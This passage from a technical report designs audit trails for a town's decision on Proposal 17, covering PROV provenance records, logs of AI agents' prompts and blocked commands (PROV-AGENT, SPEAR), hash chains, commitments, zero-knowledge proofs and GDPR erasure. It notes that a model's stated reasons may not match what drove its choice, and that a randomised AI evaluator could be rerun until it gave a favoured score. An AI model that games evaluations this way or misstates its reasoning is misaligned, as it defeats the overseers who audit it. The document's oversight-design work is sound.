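| Invalidation | `wasInvalidatedBy(rule-3, rule-change, -)` | The rule change ended the life of version 3 |
| Specialisation | `specializationOf(amended-text, proposal-17)` | The amended text is a more specific form of Proposal 17 |
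| Bundle | `bundle ledger ... endBundle` | The statements in between form a named set |

PROV also has an end relation, the counterpart of start, and a membership relation, which places an entity in a collection. A derivation can be marked more specifically as a revision, quotation or primary source. Two entities that present aspects of the same thing, like the two texts of Proposal 17, are alternates. Influence is the broadest relation. Every relation in the table except specialisation and the bundle implies it, but Moreau and Missier recommend using the specific relation and expect influence to be useful mainly in queries.

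PROV defines generation narrowly as the instant when production finishes, and use as the instant when use begins. Start and use are independent, so recording the objection as the trigger for the arbitration does not imply that the arbiter read it. Recording that the arbiter read it requires a separate `used` statement.

In a specialisation, the more specific entity inherits every attribute of the general one. If the original and amended texts are both specialisations of `proposal-17`, and a clerk marks `proposal-17` as "adopted", software that follows the standard will infer that the town adopted both texts. To record that the town adopted only the amended text, the clerk has to attach the status to `amended-text` instead.

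### Proposal 17 in PROV-N

These 17 lines describe the finance office's part in the decision, the count and the arbiter's work. The line numbers are not part of the notation, and `town:` marks terms the town has defined itself.

```
 1  used(evaluation, original-text, -)
 2  used(evaluation, prices, -)
 3  wasAssociatedWith(evaluation, evaluator-f, -)
 4  actedOnBehalfOf(evaluator-f, finance-office, evaluation)
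 5  wasGeneratedBy(score, evaluation, -)
 6  used(casting, score, -)

 7  entity(vote-f, [town:choice="yes"])
 8  wasGeneratedBy(vote-f, casting, 2026-03-03T14:05:00)
 9  wasAttributedTo(vote-f, finance-office)
10  entity(rule-4, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
11  used(count, vote-f, -)
12  wasAssociatedWith(count, housing-office, rule-4)
13  wasInformedBy(arbitration, count)
14  wasStartedBy(arbitration, objection, -, -)
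15  wasAssociatedWith(arbitration, arbiter, rule-4)
16  wasGeneratedBy(amended-text, arbitration, -)
17  wasDerivedFrom(amended-text, original-text,
                   [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

The evaluation is an activity and the vote is an entity. No line declares the evaluation as an activity, because the first argument of a `used` statement must be one. The evaluator acts on behalf of the finance office in line 4 but produces only a score. A separate activity, `casting`, produces the vote, and line 9 attributes the vote to the office. If the evaluation produced the vote directly, the record would leave out the director who approved the vote.

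The voting rule is a plan, which PROV defines as a set of actions or steps that agents intend to take to reach a goal. It appears in lines 12 and 15 because both the count and the arbitration relied on version 4.

A reader can trace the amended text back from line 16. The text came from the arbitration, which used something the count produced (line 13). The count used the vote (line 11), which came from the casting (line 8). The casting used the score (line 6), which came from an evaluation that used contractors' prices (lines 5 and 2). With similar lines for the other four participants, the whole decision takes about 60 lines, plus those for the objection.

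### One bundle for each log

Lines 1 to 6 belong in the finance office's private log and lines 7 to 17 on the shared ledger. PROV can represent this split with bundles. Each local log becomes a bundle, and so does the ledger:

```
document
  bundle fin:log-14
    ...lines 1 to 6...
  endBundle

  bundle town:ledger-p17
    ...lines 7 to 17...
    entity(fin:log-14, [prov:type='prov:Bundle',
                        town:root="b81d..."])
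    wasAttributedTo(fin:log-14, finance-office)
  endBundle
endDocument
```

Only an auditor with access to both layers would see this complete document. The other participants get the ledger's bundle, which names the finance office's bundle without containing it. This works because a bundle is itself an entity, so anyone can describe it from outside. Moreau and Missier give a similar example in which some of the W3C's documents have restricted access and the public record uses only their identifiers.

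PROV has no field for a hash, but it allows extra attributes, so the town can attach hashes in three places. The Merkle root goes on the entity for the local bundle (`town:root` here). The commitment to the log entry that authorised the vote goes on `vote-f`, and the hash of each text goes on the entity for that text. A bundle's hash has to stay outside the bundle, because adding it would change the data it covers.

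A PROV bundle's identifier refers to one fixed set of statements, so the finance office can't keep adding statements to `fin:log-14` as it could with a log file. It needs a new bundle for each batch it anchors, such as `fin:log-15` for the next hour. This suits hourly anchoring because each bundle then has one root that never changes.

Bundles also need a fixed serialisation, because two sets of statements that differ only in order or repetition would have different hashes. Cheney and colleagues treat such sets as the same, but acknowledge that digital signature software has good reason to distinguish documents that PROV treats as equivalent.

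Readers can also use bundles to state where a record came from. In an example by Moreau and Missier, Bob observes the first version of a report being made, Alice observes the second, and each writes a bundle. An aggregator merges the two bundles into a third and states that the third was derived from both. An auditor of Proposal 17 could do the same after opening the finance office's log. Attributing a bundle to the finance office does not show that the office wrote it, so a signature is still needed.

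### Use is not influence, and silence is not absence

Line 2 records that the finance office's evaluation used contractors' prices, and line 5 records that it produced the score. In PROV, one cannot infer from these two lines that the prices affected the score. Moreau and Missier compare this to a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but few people would say that the picture derives from that paint.

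Use followed by generation is thus necessary for a derivation but not sufficient. The finance office has to assert the derivation separately:

```
wasDerivedFrom(score, prices, evaluation, g1, u1)
```

Here `u1` identifies the use of the prices and `g1` the generation of the score. The statement is more precise than a derivation without these identifiers, but it's still the office's own claim. PROV doesn't specify how to determine whether a derivation took place. If the evaluator is an AI, an auditor could rerun the evaluation several times with the prices and several times without them, since a single pair of runs might differ by chance. A clear difference in the scores would support the office's claim.

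Longer chains need the same caution, because neither derivation nor communication is transitive. Suppose the housing office is carrying out one long review. The tenants' union reads a draft from it on Monday, and the housing office reads the finance office's estimates on Tuesday. The union's work used something from the review, and the review used something from the finance office, but the estimates can't have reached the union through a draft that was finished before the housing office read them. An auditor who traces the amended text back to the prices therefore finds things that may have affected it, and still has to establish which of them did.

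A missing statement is ambiguous too. In most positions, a dash means that something exists but the author has not identified it. In an association, a dash in place of the plan can also mean that there was no plan. A reader of `wasAssociatedWith(count, housing-office, -)` could not tell whether the housing office followed a plan, or whether the count ignored the voting rule.

The absence of a whole statement is also ambiguous. If a search of the ledger's bundle finds no objections, there may have been none, or nobody may have converted them into PROV. To find out which, the town has to check outside the graph that the bundle covers every ledger entry up to the deadline.

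PROV does have one way to state that a set is empty. When the housing office closes the case, it can write:

```
entity(appeals-p17, [prov:type='prov:EmptyCollection'])
```

If the disability council's appeal is later listed as a member of `appeals-p17` in the same bundle, a PROV validator will reject the bundle, since an empty collection can't have members. An explicit statement that there were no appeals is therefore easier to refute than a record that doesn't mention appeals. But if the housing office leaves the appeal out, the validator can't detect the omission.

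### Checking a graph for contradictions

Cheney and colleagues call a set of PROV statements valid if it describes a consistent history. They note that this is closer to logical consistency than to logical validity. To check validity, a program first adds the statements that follow from those already present and merges statements about the same thing. It then works out which events must come before others and looks for contradictions and forbidden combinations. Checking is recommended but not required, so the recipient of a PROV file can't assume anyone has done it.

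Two of the constraints on order are useful for Proposal 17. An entity that triggers an activity must exist by the time the activity starts. A derived entity must be strictly newer than its source. Suppose a clerk links the council's objection to the wrong version of the text:

```
wasDerivedFrom(objection, amended-text)
```

Taken alone, the line looks harmless. Together with lines 14 and 16 it implies:

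```
gen(objection)      ≤  start(arbitration)     line 14
start(arbitration)  ≤  gen(amended-text)      line 16
gen(amended-text)   <  gen(objection)         the clerk's line
```

`gen` is the moment an entity comes into being. The middle step also uses the rule that an activity can't produce anything before it starts. Together, the three lines require the objection to come into being before itself, so the validator rejects the record.

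A slightly different version of the mistake would go undetected. If the clerk wrote `used(drafting, amended-text, -)`, the drafting could, under PROV's constraints, have produced the objection, continued, and later used the amended text. This order is odd but possible. Most ordering constraints also allow two events to happen at once. Only a loop that contains a strict "earlier than" is a contradiction, and in PROV the strict step comes from a derivation.

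Clock times play no part in these checks. The ledger could record the finance office's vote at 14:05 and the count's use of that vote at 13:00, and the record would still be valid. Cheney and colleagues chose this because different systems' clocks may not agree. Software may flag suspicious times, but it doesn't have to. A PROV validator therefore can't determine whether an objection met a 5 p.m. deadline, so the town has to rely on the order of entries in the ledger.

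Times do matter when two statements describe the same event. If one line has the casting produce `vote-f` at 14:05 and another has it produce the same vote at 17:30, the validator tries to merge them, finds two different times and rejects the record. It is much more lenient with attributes, which it simply combines:

```
entity(vote-f, [town:choice="yes"])
entity(vote-f, [town:choice="no"])
```

After merging, the vote has both "yes" and "no" as values of `town:choice`, and the record is still valid. PROV doesn't define what `town:choice` means, so the two values don't count as a contradiction under its rules. The town needs its own program to check that each vote has exactly one choice.

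Validators also check each bundle separately. If the finance office's log has a "no" vote and the ledger has a "yes" vote from the same office, both bundles can be valid, and so can the document that contains them. An auditor who merges the bundles before validating them will catch some contradictions, such as two times for the same event, but not the conflicting votes. The field-by-field comparison that Zhou added to his verifier is therefore still necessary. The W3C published a method for linking statements across bundles in PROV-LINKS, a note separate from the four Recommendations.

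A record without contradictions can still be false. The housing office could add an activity called `access-review`, give it plausible start and end times, and state that it used the town's accessibility guidelines. The graph would be valid even if nobody carried out the review.

### Votes, rules, authority and tamper evidence

PROV is a model for any subject, from paintings to web pages, and has no concepts specific to collective decisions. Designers can add their own types, roles and attributes as long as they preserve the meaning of the existing terms. The town would need additions in four areas.

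PROV does not define a vote type, so `vote-f` in the example is an entity with an attribute that the town made up. A general PROV program can trace where the vote came from, but it has no rules for counting votes, limiting each participant to one, or recognizing four participants as a quorum. The town would have to define its own vote type with the ballot's fields and write a separate program to count the votes.

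PROV also lacks norms. A plan represents what agents intended to do, and Moreau and Missier set no requirements for its content or format. The line that links the count to version 4 doesn't show that the housing office followed version 4 or was obliged to. PROV's relations are in the past tense and cannot express that an objection *must* lead to arbitration.

ADAPT Centre's *The GDPR Provenance ontology* (2017) shows how an extension can add this. It covers consent and the handling of personal data under the EU's data-protection law, and it describes both what should happen and what did happen. The town could record the required steps for a rights objection in the same way, then compare them with the steps in the graph. The comparison would show whether the ledger had an objection and an adopted text but no arbitration between them.

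Recording a delegation does not show that the agent was entitled to act, although the term suggests it does. Moreau and Missier define delegation as an assignment of authority and responsibility to an agent, "by itself or by another agent", so someone who appoints herself to act for the town fits the definition. In their example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the model does not specify to what degree. Line 15 records that the arbiter was responsible for the arbitration, but not that the rules empowered her. The town can add her role to that line and state that the arbitration relied on the roll in the ledger's second entry, but a reader still has to check the powers listed there.

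Finally, PROV has no built-in way to detect tampering. Anyone who can edit a PROV file can change a relation and still leave a valid graph. The hashes and signatures needed to detect the change have to come from the logs and the ledger that hold the file.

### PROV-AGENT records what happened inside an evaluation

The 17 lines record the finance office's evaluation as a single step, but an auditor may want to know which instructions the model received, which settings it ran with and what it answered. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover these details. The extension is designed for scientific workflows in which AI agents make some of the decisions, and it borrows terms from MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools.

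| Added type | Kind in PROV | In the finance office's log |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The evaluator |
| AgentTool | Activity | One run of its scoring tool |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to the language model |
| Prompt, ResponseData | Entity | The instructions sent and the answer received |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| Campaign, Workflow, Task | Activity | The overall project and its other steps |
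| DomainData | Entity | Prices, proposal text, final score |
| SchedulingData, TelemetryData | Entity | Where the step ran, and its use of processors and disk |

Ordinary PROV relations connect these types. A model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which the record attributes to the agent. The record also links the tool run to the call that informed it. An auditor can therefore move from the evaluator's prompts to the other steps of the decision without switching between logs.

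Souza and colleagues built the extension into Flowcept, an open-source program for collecting provenance. A developer adds a one-line marker to a tool's code, and Flowcept then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model captures each prompt, response and setting. Staff don't have to write the record by hand, but a call that bypasses the wrapper is not recorded. The first version stores only the agent's name and identifier, although the provenance model has room for details such as a tool's version. The finance office would have to add such details to prove which version of its evaluator it had used.

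The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors near the printer collect data on each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts how different control settings would affect the next layer, and another program scores the options. An AI agent then uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs in the cloud, to choose one. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake could spread through thousands of layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers used a workflow that imitates the printing process across the same three kinds of computer.

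They showed how the resulting graph could answer five kinds of question:

1. What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, which scores did it have, and what reasons did it give?
3. Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later steps?
5. Where did wrong data come from, and where did they spread?

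All five queries would be useful for Proposal 17. If a contractor admitted that its price list was wrong, the fifth query could find every score that might depend on it. But someone has to notice that a decision is wrong before running the queries about errors. The reasons in the second query are text that the model wrote, and they may not be what determined its choice. The fourth query follows chains of use and generation, which by PROV's definition show only where influence was possible.

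Souza and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary. They demonstrate the queries but give no figures for how much Flowcept slows a workflow or how often it misses a step. Flowcept also gathers its records in a central database, which suits laboratories that work together. The five participants in Proposal 17 would each need a separate installation, or the finance office's prices would be stored in the same database as the council's medical statements.

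### SPEAR records refusals

The most important fact in the history of Proposal 17 is arguably that the original text was not adopted. The 17 lines show that the objection triggered the arbitration, but not that the rule blocked the adoption.

Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, address a similar problem with coding agents. When a safety rule stops an agent from running a command, many systems report only the rejection. Their system, SPEAR, adds the blocked command to the graph as an action with a status, a reason, the policy's identifier and the decision. In their sample trace, an agent runs some tests, then tries a shell command, which SPEAR blocks because the policy forbids network commands. The code that checks the rule also writes the reason, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

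The town could describe the blocked adoption in the same way:

```
activity(adopt-original,
         [town:status="blocked",
          town:reason="open rights objection",
          town:rule="version 4",
          town:decision="refer to arbiter"])
```

Stored queries on such records can answer three kinds of question. A "why" query lists the actions in a run in order, a "why-not" query finds blocked actions and their reasons, and an "impact" query finds other actions that used the same file. SPEAR also records who approved a risky action, which would help the town with authority as well as norms. PROV-AGENT has no dedicated fields for refusals, whereas SPEAR focuses on actions and policies rather than prompts.

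The town should not copy SPEAR's use of PROV's `wasInformedBy` relation. SPEAR links each action to its predecessor with this relation to record their order, but in PROV it means that one activity used something the other had produced. If the town linked the five votes this way, a PROV program would infer that each voter after the first had used something from the previous one, and votes cast independently would look coordinated. The ledger's entry numbers already give the order, so the town can keep `wasInformedBy` for cases where information passed between activities.

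SPEAR uses `wasAssociatedWith` to link actions to the run they belong to, but in PROV that link should point to an agent. The graph can still be valid, because PROV allows an activity to be an agent too, but it then makes the run responsible and does not identify the software or person behind it. For Proposal 17, the link should point to a participant or the arbiter.

The tests so far are small. Aryan and Ekaputra had an agent repair a small Python project with failing tests, five times under each of three retry settings. All 15 runs succeeded, in a median of 4 to 5.5 seconds depending on the setting, and the three queries took a median of 13 to 31 milliseconds. Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested how accurately the queries reconstruct what happened, or whether developers find bugs faster with them than with ordinary logs.

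### AuditWeave starts from the hash chain

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a Python library that puts tamper evidence first and uses its own small vocabulary instead of PROV. Its six event types, with possible examples from the finance office, are source (the price list), retrieval (the selection of relevant prices), transformation (the calculation of average costs), inference (the model's answer), decision (the yes vote) and attestation (the director's approval). Each event records the person, model or program responsible and links to the earlier events it depends on.

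The library stores the events in a hash chain. An event can hold the hash of a source document instead of the document's contents, which keeps the price list out of the log. For a given decision, a "navigator" returns everything upstream in reading order, along with the result of the chain check. An auditor who doesn't know PROV or a query language could use this output more easily than a graph of 60 lines.

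Nakrani altered test logs 2,000 times by editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event or inserting a forged one. The chain check detected every alteration, as he expected from the design. But it would not detect changes by an attacker who controls the storage and recomputes all the hashes. Publishing the latest hash outside the owner's control would remedy this, but he leaves that to future work. Recording took about 22 microseconds per event, and checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

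An AuditWeave link records that one event depends on another but, unlike PROV, doesn't distinguish use from derivation. A program that converted the log to PROV would have to choose between `used`, which might understate the connection, and `wasDerivedFrom`, which might imply an influence that nobody has established. An attestation names the director but isn't signed, so it can't prove that she approved the vote. Nakrani plans to add signed attestations.

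If the participants already keep hash-chained logs and anchor them on the shared ledger, AuditWeave's chain would add little protection. Its navigator would be more useful, and the town could build a similar one on PROV bundles. The town's navigator would also have to mark the steps based only on use, so that an auditor does not assume that everything the finance office consulted helped decide its vote.

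## Inspecting and erasing private records

An auditor who wants to trace the amended text of Proposal 17 back to the contractors' prices has to look inside the finance office's log. Handing over the whole log would give the auditor every contractor's prices. With commitments, the office can instead open one entry, disclose a few of its fields, or prove a statement about it without opening it.

### Opening an entry, or part of one

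Suppose a tribunal wants to know whether the director approved the finance office's vote. The office sends the tribunal the relevant log entry, its salt and an inclusion proof. The tribunal learns everything in the entry and its position in the batch, but nothing about the contents of the other entries. The check takes a fraction of a second and, for a short entry, uses less than a kilobyte of data.

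The tribunal should choose the entry itself, which it can do because the vote on the ledger cites a particular commitment. The office can't take back an opening. Anyone who obtains the entry and its salt can repeat the check against the ledger, so the office could not plausibly call a leaked copy a forgery.

If the entry also contains prices, the office can keep them hidden, provided it committed to each field separately when it wrote the entry:

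```
f₁ = H(s₁ ‖ "evaluator" ‖ "version 4")
f₂ = H(s₂ ‖ "score"     ‖ "81")
f₃ = H(s₃ ‖ "prices"    ‖ price list)
f₄ = H(s₄ ‖ "approved"  ‖ director's name)
c  = H(f₁ ‖ f₂ ‖ f₃ ‖ f₄)
```

To disclose only the score, the office sends the second field, its salt s₂, and the hashes f₁, f₃ and f₄. The auditor computes f₂, then c, and checks c as before. Each hidden field adds 32 bytes to the message. The field's name is part of the hash, so the office can't present an 81 from another field as the score. SD-JWT, an internet format for signed credentials, uses salted hashes in the same way, which lets a person prove her age without showing her address.

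*Mandato*, the design for controlling what AI agents may do, applies selective commitments to the details of an agent's actions. If an agent makes a payment, the log can hold a commitment to the amount, the version of the authorisation that applied, and the result of each check, such as whether the amount was below the limit. An auditor can read that the payment passed the check without seeing the amount, but must trust the software's result until someone opens the commitment. The design is meant to avoid storing personal data in bulk, but somebody still has to keep each value that an auditor may later want to see. The designer described the system while it was still being built and reported no measurements.

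Disclosing only selected fields can mislead. The finance office could disclose a score of 81 and withhold a field in which its evaluator warned about wheelchair users. The town's rules should therefore set the list of fields for every evaluation and specify which ones an auditor may demand.

### Proving compliance without opening anything

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner of secret data can convince others that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else about it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, apply this to automated decisions. The decision-maker publishes three commitments, A to its rule, B to the data in one case and C to the result, and then proves that they belong together:

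```
public:  A, B, C
secret:  rule f, data x, result y, salts s₁, s₂, s₃
claim:   A = H(s₁ ‖ f),  B = H(s₂ ‖ x),  C = H(s₃ ‖ y),
         and y = f(x)
```

To build the proof, software translates the claim into a long list of additions and multiplications. The decision-maker's computer works out every intermediate value and condenses the calculation into a short proof. An auditor checks the proof with a public verification key, without seeing any of the values. If the claim is false, finding a proof that passes is infeasible in practice.

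Many of these systems need a setup step that generates the keys from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements. Several parties can generate the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them behaves honestly and destroys its share of the secret numbers. If all five participants took part, the tenants' union would only have to trust itself.

*Accountable Algorithms* uses these proofs to establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. They don't think publishing the source code is enough. Tax evaders could use it to avoid an audit, and the code alone doesn't prove that the authority ran it. Their procedure has four steps:

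1. Publish a commitment to the rule before any cases arrive.
2. For each case, publish commitments to the data and the result.
3. Prove in zero knowledge that the committed rule turns that data into that result.
4. If someone challenges the result, open the commitments to a court.

Every case refers to the same commitment A, so outsiders can see that the rule stayed the same without seeing its contents. A proof can also cover one property of a decision, such as that a credit score would not change if the applicant's gender were reversed. The housing office could use this kind of proof for the amended text of Proposal 17, showing for each repair request that a fault blocking a disabled tenant's access got at least the minimum rank, without publishing the tenant's file. The ranking formula is short, so the proof should take little computation.

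If a program makes random choices, a decision-maker can rerun it until it gives the answer they want. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose deriving all the random choices from one starting number, or seed, that the decision-maker can't control. They suggest making the seed by combining a number the decision-maker committed to in advance with numbers from other people. This matters for AI evaluators, which often choose their words partly at random. If the finance office had to commit to its evaluator, instructions and data before it learned the seed, and the software were otherwise repeatable, five runs would give the same score, so the office would gain nothing by logging only the last. It could still try out different price files before committing to one.

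Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. Proposal 17 is an example. Even if the housing office had proved that it applied the original formula correctly to every request, wheelchair users would still have waited longer for lift repairs. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that verified software may follow a specification that is unlawful or bad policy.

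### A public ledger of secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a design close to a dual-layer audit trail for court-ordered surveillance in the United States. A law enforcement agency asks a judge for an order, then uses it to demand a suspect's data from a technology company. The judge often seals the order, and the company is often forbidden to tell the suspect. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US agencies in 2016. According to Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, courts forget about many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent in practice.

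In the design, judges, agencies and companies keep their documents in local storage and post to a public ledger:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its data request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers the data.
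4. After the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the order.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed three kinds of proof on a computer with 16 processor cores. The committed texts were 16 to 1,232 bytes long, and the times below are for the longest:

| Statement proved | Time to check | Verification key |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can open this commitment | A few milliseconds | 10.6 KB |
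| Two commitments have the same content | A few milliseconds | 20.8 KB |
| The content matches one of 100 other commitments | 40 milliseconds | 1.0 MB |
| The content matches one of 1,000 other commitments | 338 milliseconds | 10.2 MB |

Each proof was 287 bytes long. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the keys for creating proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size. The last two rows are included because a proof that two particular commitments match also reveals which judge authorised a request and when. Hiding the order among 1,000 others conceals this, but requires a larger key and makes checking slower.

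The design also produces statistics without collecting the underlying numbers in one place. A judge who issued seven orders can split that number into random-looking shares, such as 12, −30 and 25, and send each share to a different server. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all the judges, and the servers' totals add up to the national total. Frankle and colleagues proposed twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court, and even eleven of them together could not work out a judge's number. Adding up figures from 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. The calculation took nearly eight minutes when 300 judges did it directly among themselves. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold took tens of minutes for large groups. The participants in Proposal 17 could use the same method to publish the total number of complaints or faults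 they had examined.

Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can guarantee that the ledger matches events. If an agency sends a company a different request from the one it committed to, the company can report the mismatch. If the two collude and post nothing, a judge can catch them only later, when the data are used as evidence in a trial. The design also assumes that judges record their orders faithfully. The tests all ran on one machine with invented data. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported at the time that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

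### Proving what an AI model calculated

Those proofs compare short texts, such as the email address in an order and the one in a request. A proof about the finance office's evaluator would take far more work because it would have to cover every calculation inside a language model. Researchers have made rapid progress on such proofs. zkLLM, published in 2024, produced a proof for models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with roughly 120 million parameters. zkPyTorch, also from 2025, took about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that rate, a proof for a 400-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

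The town could wait that long for a single contested evaluation, but not for a year of repair requests. And if the finance office rents a commercial model, only the supplier could produce the proof, because the office doesn't have the model's parameters.

| Method | What the auditor learns | What stays hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open one entry | The whole entry and its position | The other entries | Under a kilobyte for a short entry |
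| Disclose selected fields | Those fields and the number of others | The other fields' values | 32 bytes per hidden field |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed result follows from the committed rule and data | Rule, data and result | Seconds or minutes for short texts; minutes to hours for language models |

For the evaluations in Proposal 17, the town would do better to appoint an auditor whom all five participants trust with selected fields. Zero-knowledge proofs suit the ranking formula better because the calculation is small and the tenants' files should stay private.

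### Refusals and lost logs

A commitment gives nobody a legal right to see the private record behind it. Fu and colleagues leave disclosure to existing powers such as subpoenas, but the town should write its own rule. The rule could let the arbiter demand entries that bear on an open objection, and let the tribunal demand any entry that a party cites in an appeal. No other participant would have this power, because otherwise the housing office could demand the complaints about itself.

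The demand should go on the ledger, with the commitment it concerns, its legal basis and a deadline. The participant then records on the ledger that it has opened the entry to the tribunal, that it has lost the entry, or that it refuses and why. In Frankle and colleagues' design, an agency that rejects an audit request must send its reasons to a judge, who confirms or overturns the refusal and informs the public.

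If the deadline passes without an answer, readers can't tell why the commitment remains unopened. The finance office may be hiding an embarrassing entry, it may have lost the entry or only the salt, or it may have published 32 random bytes instead of a real commitment. Kroll and colleagues point out that an overseer would know the committer had failed to honour its commitment, but not how. They suggest that the overseer could assume the worst about the missing file, and compare this to a US civil procedure rule that lets a court presume lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it. That rule applies only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, so a disk failure would not be enough.

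The town can require the first proof in Frankle and colleagues' table with every important commitment. The proof shows that the office could open the commitment at the time of publication, which rules out the possibility that it published random bytes instead. The office may still lose the entry the next day, so the auditor should also open a few randomly chosen entries each year.

The ledger can't restore a lost log, but its hashes can authenticate a copy from elsewhere. If the finance office loses its price list and a contractor still has the identical file, the office can prove that this is the list it used, provided the salt has survived. It should therefore back up the salts separately from the entries. The office could also encrypt a backup of its log and divide the key among the other four participants so that any three can recover it together. But any three could then also read the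 log without permission, which the disability council would be unlikely to accept for medical statements.

The town's rules should also let a participant's vote stand even if the participant can't produce its evaluation. Otherwise, the finance office could undo the 3–2 majority weeks later by deleting a file. The town should hold the missing evidence against the office in any dispute about its evaluation.

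### Erasing data when the ledger is permanent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. Suppose a wheelchair user gave the disability council a medical statement and later asks the council to delete it. The council can delete the statement from its log, but the 32-byte commitment stays on the append-only ledger, so the council needs to know whether the commitment is still her personal data.

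In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace names are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing EU banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not look up the codes. An organisation must also tell people about the recipients of their data, but for that duty the court looked at whether the organisation itself could identify the people when it collected the data.

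The case concerned coded comments, not hashes, so applying it to a ledger is an inference. While the council has the statement and the salt, it can link the commitment to the woman, so the commitment is personal data for the council. The finance office sees only the ledger and probably can't identify her. The council should still tell its members, before they hand over their statements, that commitments to those statements will go on a ledger others can read. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar holder-by-holder test to the GDPR.

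The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, completed its guidance on blockchains on 7 July 2026 with *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines treat even a salted hash as personal data, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). They are more favourable to a "perfectly hiding" commitment, which becomes useless once its owner has deleted the data and the secret random number.

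A salted hash is not perfectly hiding, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt. A Pedersen commitment withstands even that. It uses two public numbers, g and h, and a random number r, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime:

```
c = g^m · h^r
```

Here m is the hidden value, such as the hash of the medical statement. For any other value of m there is also an r that gives the same c, so once the council has deleted r, c fits every possible statement equally well and no amount of computing can identify the right one. While r exists, the council can't claim that it committed to a different statement, as long as nobody knows the exponent that turns g into h.

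Encrypting the statement, putting it on the ledger and later deleting the key would be a worse choice, because the complete encrypted statement would remain there and an attacker might break the encryption decades later. The draft guidelines include a warning to this effect, according to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* (2025). In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May says the final version differs little from the draft and stresses that the regulators don't accept the technology as an excuse for breaking the law.

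According to heise online's *Right to erasure*, the draft handled erasure requests by making the data on the chain anonymous. This works only if the chain doesn't identify anyone directly and the organisation deletes all data elsewhere that would identify someone indirectly. The council therefore has to prepare for erasure before it logs the first statement. If it puts 40 statements into one entry, deleting one of them makes the entry impossible to open. If each statement has its own entry and random number, the council can delete one person's entry and number and keep only the leaf hash in the Merkle tree. The inclusion proofs for the other 39 will still work.

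Finding every copy may be harder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that retain information between tasks, warns that a deleted record's content can survive in material derived from it. The council's evaluator might have stored a summary of the statement or quoted it in its reasons, and the arbiter may have received a copy. PROV's derivation links could help the council find such material, if its software recorded them. The survey reviewed 435 works and found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they discard it.

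Erasure also weakens the audit. Fu and colleagues mask the values that a company writes to its database so that their permanent log contains no personal data to delete. An auditor then can't check rules that depend on those values, so their system doesn't allow such rules for stored data. For Proposal 17, deleting the medical statements would leave the objection on the ledger without evidence that the lift test was sound. The council could keep the statements under the exception for legal claims while an appeal is possible. Before deleting them, it could ask the independent reviewer to repeat the test and sign a summary that identifies nobody.

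### What times and names still reveal

A ledger entry can reveal private information even when the commitment in it reveals nothing. Fu and colleagues hash their sharing agreements because even an agreement to share a prostate test result suggests that the patient is a man. But the ledger entry also contains the patient's blockchain address, the data provider's address and the date. Anyone who links the patient's address to a person can see when that person made agreements and with which providers.

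Frankle and colleagues had the same worry, that in a district with little crime, a criminal group might change its behaviour because a local judge had posted a commitment. They suggest that a judge could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. The town can't do this for votes, since readers need to know who voted, but it can limit what the anchors reveal. If the disability council published a separate commitment for each medical statement, and a new one appeared the day after a neighbour's accident, people in her building might guess whose it was. The council should publish only the root of each batch, at fixed times, and pad each batch to a constant size with dummy entries.

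Organisations' names are not usually personal data, but the names of the arbiter and of any clerk who signs for the housing office are. The arbiter's name has to stay readable for as long as anyone may challenge her authority. The clerk can sign with the office's key, and the office can note in its own log who used the key and delete the name later.

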